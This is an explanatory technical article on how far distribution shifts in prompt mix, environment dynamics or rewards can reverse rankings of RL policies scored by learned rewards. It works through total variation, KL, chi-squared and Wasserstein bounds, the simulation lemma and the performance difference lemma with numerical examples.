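# How stable are policy rankings based on learned rewards when the distribution shifts slightly?

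## What does it mean to rank policies with a learned reward?

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives a probability for each action in each situation. A reward function scores the actions, and the better of two policies is the one that collects more reward on average. For many tasks, such as giving helpful answers, nobody can write the reward function down, so developers estimate one from data, often from people's choices between two answers. This estimate, called the learned reward, stands in for the true reward, which the developers care about but cannot observe directly. Ranking policies with a learned reward means sorting them by the average score each would earn under the estimate.

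Such rankings are useful when trying every candidate costs too much. *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a recommendation system where a team has many policies but, for reasons of cost and safety, can show only a few of them to live users. The team uses the ranking to choose those few. But the ranking holds for one set of situations, one environment and one reward function, and all of these can differ slightly once the policy is in use.

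### States, occupancy and return

The standard model of a task with many steps is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, the policy draws an action a, and the environment moves to a next state with a probability that depends only on s and a. These transition probabilities are the dynamics. The first state comes from a starting distribution of its own. Every step yields a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define the normalised return of a policy π as

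J(π, R) = (1 − γ) · E[R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …],

where E stands for the average over everything that can happen when the policy runs. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the factor in front brings their total to 1. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return does too.

One can also collect these weights by place instead of by time. The occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s taking action a. Take γ = 0.9 and a policy that earns 0 on its first step and then stays forever in a state that pays 1. The first step carries weight 0.1 and all later steps together carry 0.9, so the occupancy measure is 0.1 on the first pair and 0.9 on the second, and the return is 0.9. In general

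J(π, R) = Σ μ(s, a) · R(s, a),

with the sum running over all state-action pairs. The return is a weighted average of the reward, and hence linear in it: doubling every reward doubles the return, and the return under the sum of two reward functions is the sum of the two returns.

If policy A ranks above policy B, the margin between them (A's return minus B's) becomes Σ [μA(s, a) − μB(s, a)] · R(s, a). State-action pairs that both policies visit equally often add nothing to this sum, so even large errors in the learned reward on those pairs will not change the order of A and B.

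*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes this geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its occupancy measure, and the points of all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. (The paper omits the factor 1 − γ, so its occupancy measures add up to 1/(1 − γ) instead of 1.) A reward function is a direction in that space, and a policy's return measures how far along that direction its point lies. Changing the reward turns the direction, while changing the starting distribution or the dynamics moves the points.

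### Learning the reward from comparisons

The simplest case is a language model that answers prompts. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an episode that starts from one prompt and ends after one response. There is no next state and no later reward to discount. The prompt is the context, meaning the situation a policy faces when it acts only once, and the response is the action. With γ = 0, the occupancy measure is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the response. This simplification no longer holds when the model calls tools or browses the web over many steps, because its next input then depends on its earlier actions.

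A learned reward is trained on human comparisons between pairs of responses. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) describes the usual procedure in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which an initial model writes several responses to the same prompt, two are drawn at random, and a human labeller marks the better one. The initial model is the base policy, and labellers see only the kinds of responses it tends to write.

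To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, a labeller prefers y to y′ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])).

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward option a 73% chance, and a difference of 0.10 gives it 52.5%. Fitting the reward means searching for the function r, now usually a neural network, that makes the recorded choices most probable. Training does this by minimising a loss, the sum over all labelled pairs of the negative log probability of the recorded choice.

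This formula uses only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so, as *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) notes, nobody can observe or estimate absolute reward values from such data. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a given prompt would fit the data exactly as well. This does not affect the ranking in the one-step case, because both policies answer the same prompts and the added amount cancels out of the margin.

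### Two policies and three kinds of prompt

Suppose a chatbot receives easy, hard and rare prompts, and we are comparing two policies for answering them. The rewards below are learned rewards, averaged over each policy's possible responses.

| Context | Probability | Policy A | Policy B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Hard | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Rare | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
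| Return | | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.07 |

Policy A ranks first with a margin of 0.07. The last column is the gap function, which is A's expected reward minus B's in each context. Its weighted average is the margin: 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.07. Its span, the largest value minus the smallest, is 0.20. The ranking is vulnerable to a change in the mix of prompts because the gap is negative in the third row. If A were ahead in every context, no such change could put B first.

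### What can change

The simplest shift is a change in the mix of contexts. Suppose the share of rare prompts rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the share of easy prompts falls by the same amount. The margin between the two policies then falls from 0.07 to 0.05, even though the policies and the reward are unchanged.

In tasks with many steps, policy rankings also depend on the environment's dynamics. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives a toy example in which an agent must outrun a treadmill to reach a room with a reward of 10. At most treadmill speeds, a slight increase doesn't change the best policy, but near the agent's top speed it does, because the agent can no longer reach the room.

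The true reward may change because users come to want something else, and the learned reward may change because it is trained on a new batch of labels. Even when neither changes, the learned reward differs from the true one by some error, so policies may rank differently under the two.

The state-action pairs that the policies visit can also differ from those in the training data. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) does not count this difference as a source of shift. It defines a shift as a change in one of five mechanisms: the starting state, the observation of the state, the implementation of the policy (numerical precision or hardware, for example), the dynamics, or the reward. A policy can move away from its training data without changing any of them. That definition seems right for classifying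 shifts, but the difference still matters for a learned reward, because a policy optimised hard against the estimate will write responses that the base policy almost never wrote and that no labeller compared. A change in observation or implementation alters which actions follow from a given state, so it amounts to replacing the policy with a slightly different one.

Which of two policies ranks higher can depend on which component of the distribution shifts. Wibowo and colleagues re-sorted published results from RL-ViGen, a benchmark that changes the look of simulated robot tasks after training. On the robot-hand tasks, two training methods, SGQN and PIE-G, started out nearly level, with success rates of about 89% and 86%. PIE-G led by 60% to 32% after severe changes of colour, but SGQN led by 51% to 16% after severe changes of camera position. These figures measure task success, not learned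 reward, and "severe" may not mean the same amount of change for colour as for camera position. Still, a claim that one of the two methods is more robust needs to specify the kind of shift.

### How large is a small shift?

We need a way to measure how "slight" a shift is. The table gives four common measures and their values for the change just described, from the mix P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to the mix Q = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2).

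| Measure | Definition | From P to Q |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | Half the sum of the absolute differences in probability | ½ × (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1 |
| KL divergence | Average, under Q, of the natural logarithm of Q/P | 0.046 |
| Chi-squared divergence | Average, under Q, of Q/P, minus 1 | 0.114 |
| Wasserstein distance | Least average distance that probability must travel to turn P into Q | 0.1, if any two contexts lie at distance 1 |

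Total variation also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Here that event is "the prompt is rare", whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2. Total variation ranges from 0 to 1 and limits how far the margin can move. Some authors leave out the factor of one half and report the L1 distance, which is twice as large.

KL and chi-squared use the density ratio Q/P, which is how many times as likely a point is under the new distribution Q as under the old distribution P. For rare prompts the ratio is 2, and these prompts contribute 0.1 of the 0.114 in the chi-squared row. Both measures become infinite if a point has positive probability under Q but zero under P, whereas total variation may barely increase. Unlike the other measures, Wasserstein distance requires a definition of how far apart two contexts are, which lets it stay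 small when the new prompts closely resemble the old ones.

The same measures apply to policies. In the running example, suppose the response distributions of A and B have a total variation distance of 0.5 in every context. In each context, the largest difference between the probabilities that A and B assign to the same set of responses is then 50 percentage points. Both policies face the same prompts, so their occupancy measures are also 0.5 apart.

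### What counts as a stable ranking

The weakest stability requirement is that two policies, A and B, keep their order, meaning that the margin between them does not change sign. A flip is a reversal of that order. When there are only two policies, their order is the whole ranking.

With more than two candidates, the top policy can change even when A's lead over B is safe. If a third policy has a return of 0.749, only 0.001 separates it from A, so a very small shift could change which policy is best. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves a general version of this for changes in the reward. In normalised returns, if no reward moves by more than ε, the best attainable return moves by at most ε, but the best policy can change abruptly at a near-tie. One of the toy environments mentioned above gives a simple example. The reward is c times the agent's position, so the agent should go right when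 c is positive and left when c is negative. The best policy reverses at c = 0, where the choice hardly affects the return.

A team may also want the entire ranking to stay the same. Twelve policies make 66 pairs, and some of these will nearly always have close scores, so few rankings of that length remain unchanged. The usual measure is therefore the degree of similarity between two rankings. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones.

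The remaining option is to accept flips and measure the regret, which is the true return lost by choosing one policy when a better one was available. If the prompt mix in the example drifts to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, B leads by 0.01. A team that keeps A then loses only 0.01, provided the learned reward is accurate. When gradual drift causes a flip, the loss always starts out this small.

Statisticians reached a similar view long ago. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (Hong, Fan and Luo, 2020) traces the problem of picking the best of several alternatives back to crop yields and drug trials in the 1950s. With a finite sample, it is generally impossible to guarantee a 95% chance, say, of picking the best whatever the true means are. The chance that a procedure picks A changes continuously with the means, so it cannot jump from 5% just below a tie to 95% just above it. Bechhofer's 1954 remedy was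 the indifference zone, a difference δ below which the experimenter does not care which alternative is picked. With δ = 0.02, the flip in the drifting example would not count. One can then ask for a 95% chance of picking the best alternative whenever it leads by more than δ, or of picking a "good" alternative, one within δ of the best, whatever the means are. The second guarantee implies the first, but some procedures meet the first and not the second.

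Xu's paper points out a weakness of low regret, which is that regret reflects only what the reward measures. In chess, the moves are a means to winning, but users read a language model's output, and two policies with equal reward can behave quite differently towards them. Zero regret is therefore not enough for someone who cares about the behaviour itself.

How one should rank policies depends on which of these meanings is intended. Yang and colleagues compared ranking by estimated mean, ranking by a cautious lower bound on the estimate, and a procedure that matched the ranking to the measure in use. The lower bound, which is popular for safety reasons, did not always give lower regret, and the matched procedure did better than both.

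The same results can also look good or bad depending on the measure. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) uses a hand-designed score, not a learned reward, to rank snapshots of a robot policy from recorded successful runs, without new trials, and compares that ranking with actual task success. Over eight simulated tasks with 12 snapshots per training run, the method put the best snapshot first in only 44% of runs. But its rank correlation was 0.83 and its normalised regret 0.082, so the snapshots it ranked above the best one were mostly near the top in actual success. The baseline, ordinary validation loss, had a rank correlation of 0.52 on human demonstrations, with a wide interval of 0.01 to 0.93. On recorded policy runs with added noise, its correlation was −0.47, so it tended to rank worse snapshots higher.

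## How far can a shift in the situations faced move the gap between two policies?

When the share of rare prompts doubled in the running example, the margin fell from 0.07 to 0.05. Other shifts of the same size might do more damage or less, so a claim of stability needs a bound that covers all of them. Only the mix of contexts changes in what follows. The policies and the learned reward stay the same, so each policy has a fixed expected reward in each context and the gap function is fixed too. (Changes in the dynamics need separate treatment because their effects build up over many steps.)

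### The span inequality

Let f be any function that gives a number to each context, and let P and Q be the old and the new mix. The average of f changes by

Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] · f(x).

Both mixes add up to 1, so the differences Q(x) − P(x) add up to 0, and subtracting a constant c from every value of f leaves the sum unchanged. Aolin Xu (2020), in *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning*, picks the c that lies halfway between the smallest and largest values of f. No value of f is then further from c than half the span, so the sum is at most half the span times Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|. Half of that last sum is the total variation distance, TV for short, which gives

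|average of f under Q − average of f under P| ≤ span(f) × TV(P, Q).

Xu's theorem is about the losses of a decision-maker, but this step of the proof works for any bounded function.

This is easier to see through pairs of random draws, which *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) uses to describe total variation. If we draw one context from P and one from Q, linking the draws so that they agree as often as possible, the chance that they still differ is the total variation distance. f has the same value for both contexts when they agree, and values at most one span apart when they differ.

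The bound is exact when all the shifted probability moves from contexts where f is largest to contexts where f is smallest. For the gap function, this means moving prompts from easy to rare, as in the shift we started with, which reduces A's lead by 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02. Moving 0.1 from easy to hard is just as large a shift, but it reduces the lead by only 0.005. Moving 0.1 from rare to easy increases the lead by 0.02.

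With only two contexts, probability can move only from one to the other, so the inequality always holds with equality, as *Partially ordered models* (2010) notes. An experiment in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation* (2026) has this form. A hidden variable is 0 with probability 0.9, and the test lowers that probability to 0.1, a total variation distance of 0.8. A policy that does not probe the variable earns a high return before the shift and a much lower one after it. Suppose, for illustration, that such a policy always bets on 0 and earns 1 when it is right. Its return drops from 0.9 to 0.1. A rival that probes the variable and earns 0.8 in both cases, after the penalty for probing, would rank second before the shift and first after it.

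The bound can't be made smaller without further assumptions about f. If f is 1 on every context that loses probability and 0 on the rest, its span is 1 and its average falls by exactly the total variation distance, because these contexts form the event whose probability changes most, as *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) shows.

### Three radii for one comparison

The inequality gives very different results depending on which function we apply it to. Each row of the table shows the margin of 0.07 divided by the most the margin can change per unit of total variation. A stays ahead under every shift smaller than this quotient.

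| What we know | Largest change in the margin | Certified shift |
|---|---|---|
| All rewards lie between 0 and 1 | 2 × TV | 0.07 / 2 = 0.035 |
| A's rewards have span 0.70, B's have span 0.50 | 1.2 × TV | 0.07 / 1.2 = 0.058 |
| The gap function has span 0.20 | 0.20 × TV | 0.07 / 0.20 = 0.35 |

In the first row, each return is the average of a function with a span of at most 1, so it moves by at most the total variation distance. If A's return falls by that distance and B's rises by it, the margin shrinks by twice the distance. The second row uses the same argument with the actual span of each policy's rewards (0.90 − 0.20 for A and 0.80 − 0.30 for B). The third row applies the inequality once, to the difference between the two policies' rewards.

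The third radius is ten times the first because the part of a shift's effect that both policies share cancels out of the margin. A's return falls fastest when easy prompts turn into rare ones, and B's rises fastest when rare prompts turn into easy ones. The first two rows add these effects together, although they can't both happen in the same shift. If 0.35 of the probability moves from easy to rare, A's return falls by 0.35 × 0.70 = 0.245 and B's falls by 0.35 × 0.50 = 0.175, so A's lead shrinks by only 0.07, which is the whole margin.

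That shift is also the smallest that removes the lead. Under the new mix of 0.35 easy, 0.20 hard and 0.45 rare, both policies have a return of 0.505. Any further shift in the same direction puts B first, so the flip radius for these three contexts is exactly 0.35.

Mandal (2026), in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, also treats the difference as one function when choosing who should receive a treatment, such as a place on a welfare-to-work programme. For each person, he takes the expected effect of the treatment, with a plus sign if the policy treats that person and a minus sign if it does not. This equals the policy's expected outcome minus that of a policy that does the opposite, so it is a gap function. He then looks for the policy with the largest average gap under the worst mix of people within a given divergence of the original mix. The same new mix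 applies to both policies, as in the third row. In tests based on data from California's GAIN programme, with different counties for training and testing, he reports better results than with the usual method, which ignores the shift.

Subtracting first helps less when the two policies have opposite strengths. If A did best on easy prompts and worst on rare ones, and B did the reverse, nothing would cancel, so the span of the gap would be the sum of the two separate spans and the second and third rows would match.

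### What the larger radius takes for granted

The third row also requires the most knowledge. A team must know the largest and smallest gaps over every context that could appear after the shift, including kinds of prompt it has never seen, whereas the first row requires only the range of the reward.

Suppose users start sending a fourth kind of prompt, on which A might earn 0 and B might earn 1. The gap on those prompts could be −1, which would widen the span to 1.1 and reduce the certified shift from 0.35 to 0.07 / 1.1 = 0.064. That is still better than 0.035, but most of the advantage is lost. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) describes the same problem for statistical estimates in general. If any kind of shift is allowed, a very small one can usually change the sign of the result, so the analysis is more useful when it restricts the kinds of shift. For a chatbot,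 0.35 is the right figure if only the proportions of known kinds of prompt may change, but it is too optimistic if new kinds may arrive.

The inequality also limits the loss from keeping A after the ranking flips. B's lead under the new mix is at most the span of the gap times the total variation distance, minus A's original margin. At a distance of 0.5, the most a team could lose by keeping A is 0.10 − 0.07 = 0.03, as measured by the learned reward.

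In a task with many steps, a context can be a starting state instead of a prompt, and the fixed function is then the policy's expected return from that state. A context can also be an entire environment. *User-Oriented Robust Reinforcement Learning* (You, Yu and colleagues, 2022) considers policies trained on a slightly wrong mix of environments, where each environment is described by d numerical parameters. It proves that such a policy falls short of the best one by at most ε if the total variation distance between the training mix and the true mix is below some constant times ε to the power d. With three parameters, cutting ε by a factor of ten cuts the permitted distance by a factor of a thousand.

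This condition is much stricter than necessary for a plain average over environments. Under the span inequality, the loss is proportional to the distance, regardless of the number of parameters. The stricter condition probably comes from You and colleagues' more general measure, which gives extra weight to the environments where a policy does worst. Those weights depend on the policy and on the mix, so the function being averaged is no longer fixed.

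### A factor of two to watch for

The definition of total variation without the factor of one half is still in use. For example, *Total variation error bounds for Schrödinger-Föllmer samplers* (2026) defines it as the largest change in average over all functions with values between −1 and 1. Such functions can span 2 units, so the result is twice as large as it is with the one half.

In that convention, the flip in the running example occurs at 0.70. Anyone who compares that with a shift of 0.5 in the halved convention will wrongly conclude that A's lead is safe, when B is ahead by up to 0.03. The quickest way to tell which convention is in use is to check the largest possible value, which is 1 in the halved convention and 2 in the other.

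A second factor of two comes from using a reward's largest absolute value instead of its span. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) halves the L1 distance, as we do here, and proves that the average of a quantity with absolute value at most M changes by at most 2M times the total variation distance. This is the right bound for a quantity that ranges from −M to M. But a reward between 0 and 1 has M = 1 and a span of 1, so the bound is twice as large as it should be. Applied separately to A and B, it would guarantee the ranking only for shifts up to 0.0175.

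### When rewards have no limit

If the gap function has an infinite span, the inequality is useless. This can happen with learned rewards because the Bradley–Terry formula allows a reward difference of any size, so a reward model has no maximum or minimum unless its developers impose one.

*Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (Madras and Sezer, 2010) gives an example in which the means of two distributions stay apart even as the total variation distance between them shrinks to zero. One distribution gives n with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise, and the other always gives 0. The total variation distance between them is 1/n, but the first has mean n × 1/n = 1 for every n, while the second has mean 0.

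The same construction can reverse the order of two policies. Suppose policy A leads policy B by 0.07 in learned reward on every current prompt, and after the shift one prompt in a thousand is of a new kind on which A's learned reward is 100 below B's. A's margin becomes 0.999 × 0.07 − 0.001 × 100, or about −0.03, although the total variation distance is only 0.001. A rarer kind of prompt with a larger deficit would have the same effect, so no nonzero bound on total variation distance guarantees that the order will hold. Clipping the reward restores a finite span, but it can itself change the order.

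### Bounds from KL, chi-squared and Wasserstein distance

Other measures of shift have their own versions of the inequality. The table applies these versions to the doubling of the share of rare prompts, which lowers the margin by 0.02. The last column gives the radius, which is the size of shift below which the bound guarantees that A stays ahead. The radii are in different units, so they can't be compared with each other.

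| Measure | Bound on the change in the margin | Value for P to Q | Certified below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | span × TV | 0.020 | 0.35 |
| KL divergence | span × √(KL / 2) | 0.030 | 0.245 |
| Chi-squared divergence | standard deviation of the gap × √χ² | 0.0203 | 1.36 |
| Wasserstein distance, any two contexts at distance 1 | steepest change of the gap × W | 0.020 | 0.35 |

The chi-squared bound replaces the span with the standard deviation of the gap under the old mix. The change in the margin is the average, under P, of (density ratio minus 1) times (gap minus its mean). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most the product of the two factors' root-mean-square sizes, which are √χ² for the first and the standard deviation, here 0.06, for the second. Aolin Xu points out that this version needs the weakest assumptions about the function, which can be unbounded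 as long as its variance is finite.

Chi-squared gives a tighter bound than total variation when extreme gaps are rare. Suppose B nearly always fails on 1% of prompts, taken from the easy share, so that A leads by 0.90 on them. The margin rises to 0.078, but the span jumps to 1.0 and the radius in total variation falls from 0.35 to 0.078, which makes A's lead look more fragile even though these prompts favour A. If 0.1 of the probability now moves from easy to rare prompts, the span inequality allows the margin to fall by 0.10, so it cannot rule out a flip. The standard deviation is only about 0.10, though, and the chi-squared bound limits the fall to 0.035.

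We can also fix this while still using total variation, by understating A's lead wherever it is unusually large. If we count the 0.90 as 0.10, the margin is 0.070, the span is 0.20 and the radius is 0.35 again. This is valid because only a fall in the margin can put A behind, and the true margin is never below the understated one, whatever the new mix.

**KL divergence.** By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(KL / 2), and substituting this into the span inequality gives the second row. The resulting bound is never tighter than the one from total variation, so the total variation distance is preferable when it is known. In the running example, the KL bound guarantees the order only up to a divergence of 0.245, although the flip at 0.35 easy, 0.20 hard and 0.45 rare has a divergence of 0.43. Above a divergence of 2, the bound exceeds the span itself and so gives no information.

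KL is still useful when it is the measure of shift we have. Gibbs and Su note that it adds up over independent parts. For example, if a prompt's language and topic are independent under both mixes, the total KL divergence is the sum of the divergences for language and topic. Total variation does not add up this way. KL can also handle some unbounded gaps. If the tails of the gap are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ² (sub-Gaussian), the margin moves by at most √(2σ² × KL). This bound is exact when the gap is normally distributed with variance σ² and the shift only moves its mean. For a bounded gap, one can also compute the smallest KL divergence that changes the margin's sign, which is the idea behind *The s-value* (2021).

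If the gap is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning it changes by at most L per unit of distance between contexts, then the margin changes by at most L times the Wasserstein distance between the two context distributions. When all contexts are at distance 1 from each other, as in the table, L is the span and the Wasserstein distance equals total variation, so this bound is the same as the total variation bound.

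The Wasserstein distance helps when new contexts are close to old ones but not identical. If a software update adds a space to the end of every prompt, and no old prompt ended in a space, the old and new distributions share no prompts. Total variation is then 1, and KL and chi-squared are both infinite, but the Wasserstein distance is tiny under any sensible measure of similarity between texts.

Madras and Sezer give a purely mathematical example with a less extreme shift. Contexts are initially spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a ripple then changes their density to 1 + sin(2πnx). The total variation distance between the two distributions is about 0.32 however fine the ripple is, while the Wasserstein distance is 1/(2πn), or about 0.0016 for n = 100. If the gap changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance between contexts, the total variation bound allows the margin to move by as much as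 0.16, and the Wasserstein bound by no more than 0.0008.

L is hard to justify. Two prompts can differ by a single "not" and need opposite answers, and a policy may refuse one request and grant a nearly identical one. If the gap jumps between neighbouring prompts, L is very large, and the Wasserstein bound can be worse than the total variation bound it was meant to improve on.

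## Why can a tiny change in the dynamics reverse an order over many steps?

Under the span inequality, a shift of 0.001 in the mix of prompts moves the margin by at most 0.001 times the span of the gap. But in a task with many steps, a change in the dynamics acts at every step and its effects can carry over to later ones, so a change of 0.001 per step can reverse the order of two policies whose returns differ by 0.05.

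### A path with a small risk of failure

Suppose an agent chooses between two paths at its first step and then stays on the one it chose. We compare two new policies. Policy A takes a path with a reward of 0.90 at every step, and policy B takes a safe path with a reward of 0.85. The discount is 0.99. Returns are normalised, so they equal the per-step rewards, and A leads by 0.05.

Now the dynamics change slightly. Each step on A's path carries a 0.001 chance of permanent failure, after which the reward is zero. A is still on its path after t steps with probability 0.999 to the power t, so its return is

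0.01 × 0.90 × [1 + 0.99 × 0.999 + (0.99 × 0.999)² + …] = 0.009 / (1 − 0.98901) = 0.819.

A has lost 0.081, and B now leads by 0.031. The order already flips at a failure chance of about 0.0006, or one failure in roughly 1,700 steps. A test of a few hundred steps would probably not contain any failures.

A shift in the starting state alone does far less damage. If A had a 0.001 chance of starting in the failed state and no risk afterwards, it would lose 0.001 × 0.90 = 0.0009, about 90 times less. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, a 2026 paper on moving policies from simulators to real environments, separates the two effects in its proof. The starting-state part compares the averages of one fixed function under two distributions, so the span inequality applies to it once.

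### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, studied agents that must learn an unknown environment from experience. Such an agent plans with an estimate of the dynamics, so they bounded how wrong a policy's return can be when the estimate is slightly off. This bound, now known as the simulation lemma, applies equally when the dynamics themselves change.

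Let V(s) be the normalised return of a fixed policy when it starts from state s. This value is the reward now, weighted by 1 − γ, plus γ times the average value of the next state. Let P be the old distribution of the next state and P′ the new one, with values V and V′. The rewards are the same in both cases, so they cancel:

V′(s) − V(s) = γ × (average of V under P′ − average of V under P) + γ × (average of V′ − V under P′).

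The first bracket is the effect of one changed step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does V, and the span inequality limits the bracket to e, the largest total variation distance between P and P′ in any state. The second bracket is the same difference in value that we started with, one step later. If D is the largest such difference over all states, then D ≤ γe + γD, and therefore

D ≤ γe / (1 − γ).

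At a discount of 0.99, the multiplier is 99. In papers that do not normalise returns, the bound has (1 − γ)² in the denominator instead. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) attributes one factor of 1/(1 − γ) to adding up rewards over time and the other to the drift in the states visited. Normalising removes only the first factor.

In the example, rewards lie between 0 and 0.90, so the lemma limits A's loss to 0.90 × 99 × 0.001 = 0.089. The actual loss is 0.081. An exact version of the lemma accounts for the difference. A lecture on statistical reinforcement learning by Jamieson states it as a matrix identity, which in normalised terms becomes

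change in return = γ / (1 − γ) × average of (V under P′ − V under P),

where the outer average runs over the states the policy visits under the new dynamics. A spends 91% of its discounted time on the path, and each step there moves 0.001 of the probability from a state worth 0.90 to one worth 0. The other 9% of the time it has already failed and cannot fail again. Multiplying 0.089 by 0.91 gives 0.081.

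Lobel and Parr (2024) use this observation to derive a tighter general bound in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. The usual proof counts another share e of the probability as misplaced at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr track the overlap between the old and new state distributions, which is at least (1 − e) to the power t after t steps. This limits the change in return to γe / (1 − γ + γe). They prove that the bound can't be smaller using two states, one with reward 1 and one with reward 0, and a small chance of moving permanently from the first to the second. This is A's path with a different reward, so their bound gives A's loss exactly.

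The correction matters most when the discount is close to 1. The table keeps the failure chance at 0.001 and changes only the discount.

| Discount | 1 / (1 − discount) | A's return after the change | Actual loss | Limit from the simulation lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.892 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.819 | 0.081 | 0.089 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.899 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.082 | 0.818 | 9.0 |

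At a discount of 0.9, A keeps its lead over B. In the last row, the lemma gives no useful bound, because A cannot lose more than 0.90 anyway. But A actually loses nearly all of that, so even a better proof could not show that A stays ahead.

In tasks with a fixed number of steps, the timing of the change also matters. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) bounds the error from training a dialogue policy on simulated users, and weights the simulator's error at each turn by the number of turns left. In a ten-turn conversation, an error in the simulated user's first reply counts ten times as much as the same error in the last.

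### The performance difference lemma

The simulation lemma follows one policy through two environments. To compare two policies in one environment, we need the performance difference lemma, which goes back to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. It uses the advantage of an action, which is how much better or worse things go if the agent takes that action once and then returns to its old policy:

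Adv(s, a) = (1 − γ) R(s, a) + γ × (average of V at the next state) − V(s).

V is the value under the old policy. Let the new policy run, and add up the advantages of its actions with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. The value of each next state enters with a plus sign at one step and with a minus sign at the following step, so all of these terms cancel. What remains is the new policy's return minus V at the starting state, which on average is the old policy's return. Hence

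J(new) − J(old) = 1 / (1 − γ) × average of Adv,

where the average runs over the state-action pairs that the new policy visits. In the path example, B is the old policy and A the new one. They differ only in the first state, where A's choice has an advantage of 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. That state has a weight of 0.01 in the average, and the factor of 100 in front brings the margin back to 0.05. Once the risk of failure appears, the advantage of the same choice is 0.819 − 0.85 = −0.031.

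The lemma also limits how far apart two returns can be. In any state, the old policy's actions have an average advantage of zero. If the two policies' action distributions are at most δ apart in total variation, the span inequality limits the new policy's average advantage in that state to δ, again for rewards between 0 and 1. The returns therefore differ by at most δ / (1 − γ). For example, if a policy that otherwise gets a reward of 1 at every step has a 0.001 chance per step of a mistake that gets no reward and ends all future reward, its return falls by 0.091 at a discount of 0.99, close to the limit of 0.1. A rare slip in a policy's implementation can thus lower the return about as much as a rare failure in the environment.

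### Similar policies are not automatically safer to compare

Two nearly identical policies can be hard to rank reliably, even though any shift affects both in nearly the same way. Their returns are also nearly identical, so a smaller change is enough to reverse their order.

In the running chatbot example, suppose a third policy, C, answers as A would a tenth of the time and as B would otherwise. The gap between C and B is then a tenth of the gap between A and B in every context. The margin falls from 0.07 to 0.007, and the span of the gap falls from 0.20 to 0.02. The flip radius is the ratio of the margin to the span, so it is still 0.35.

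The same happens on the failure path. A policy that chooses A's path with probability 0.1 leads B by 0.005 before the change. The failure risk lowers its return by 0.0081, a tenth of A's loss, and the order flips at the same failure chance of 0.0006. Bounding the two returns separately, however, makes the similar pair look much less stable. Each return can move by up to 89.1 times the size of the shift, so separate bounds guarantee A's lead over B for changes below 0.00028 but the mixed policy's lead only for changes below 0.000028.

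Similarity does help with another kind of error. Suppose a developer estimates the new policy's average advantage on states that the old policy visited, because no other data exist. Kakade and Langford consider a new policy that follows a candidate with probability α and the old policy otherwise. They prove that its return rises by at least

α / (1 − γ) × [average advantage − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α))],

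where the average advantage is the candidate's, over the old policy's states, and ε is the largest size that the candidate's average advantage takes in any state. For small α, the gain is proportional to α and the penalty for using the wrong states to α². If the average advantage is positive, a small enough step therefore always ranks above the old policy. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) gives a similar condition in terms of policy distance: the average advantage must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the distance times a bound on the size of the advantages. At a discount of 0.99 the first factor is 198, so the average advantage has to be large relative to the distance.

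A change in the dynamics, by contrast, alters the advantages. The resulting error is proportional to α, as is the margin, so making the policies more alike does not shrink the error relative to the margin.

Policy distance is also a poor guide to the margin. To train a reward function, Li, Pan and colleagues (2023) assume that the difference between two returns is proportional to the distance between the policies (*Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*). This may be reasonable for their data, which come from one policy with varying amounts of added noise. But the performance difference lemma gives only an upper limit on the difference in returns, and two policies can take different actions in every state and still earn the same return.

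### When the worst case is too pessimistic

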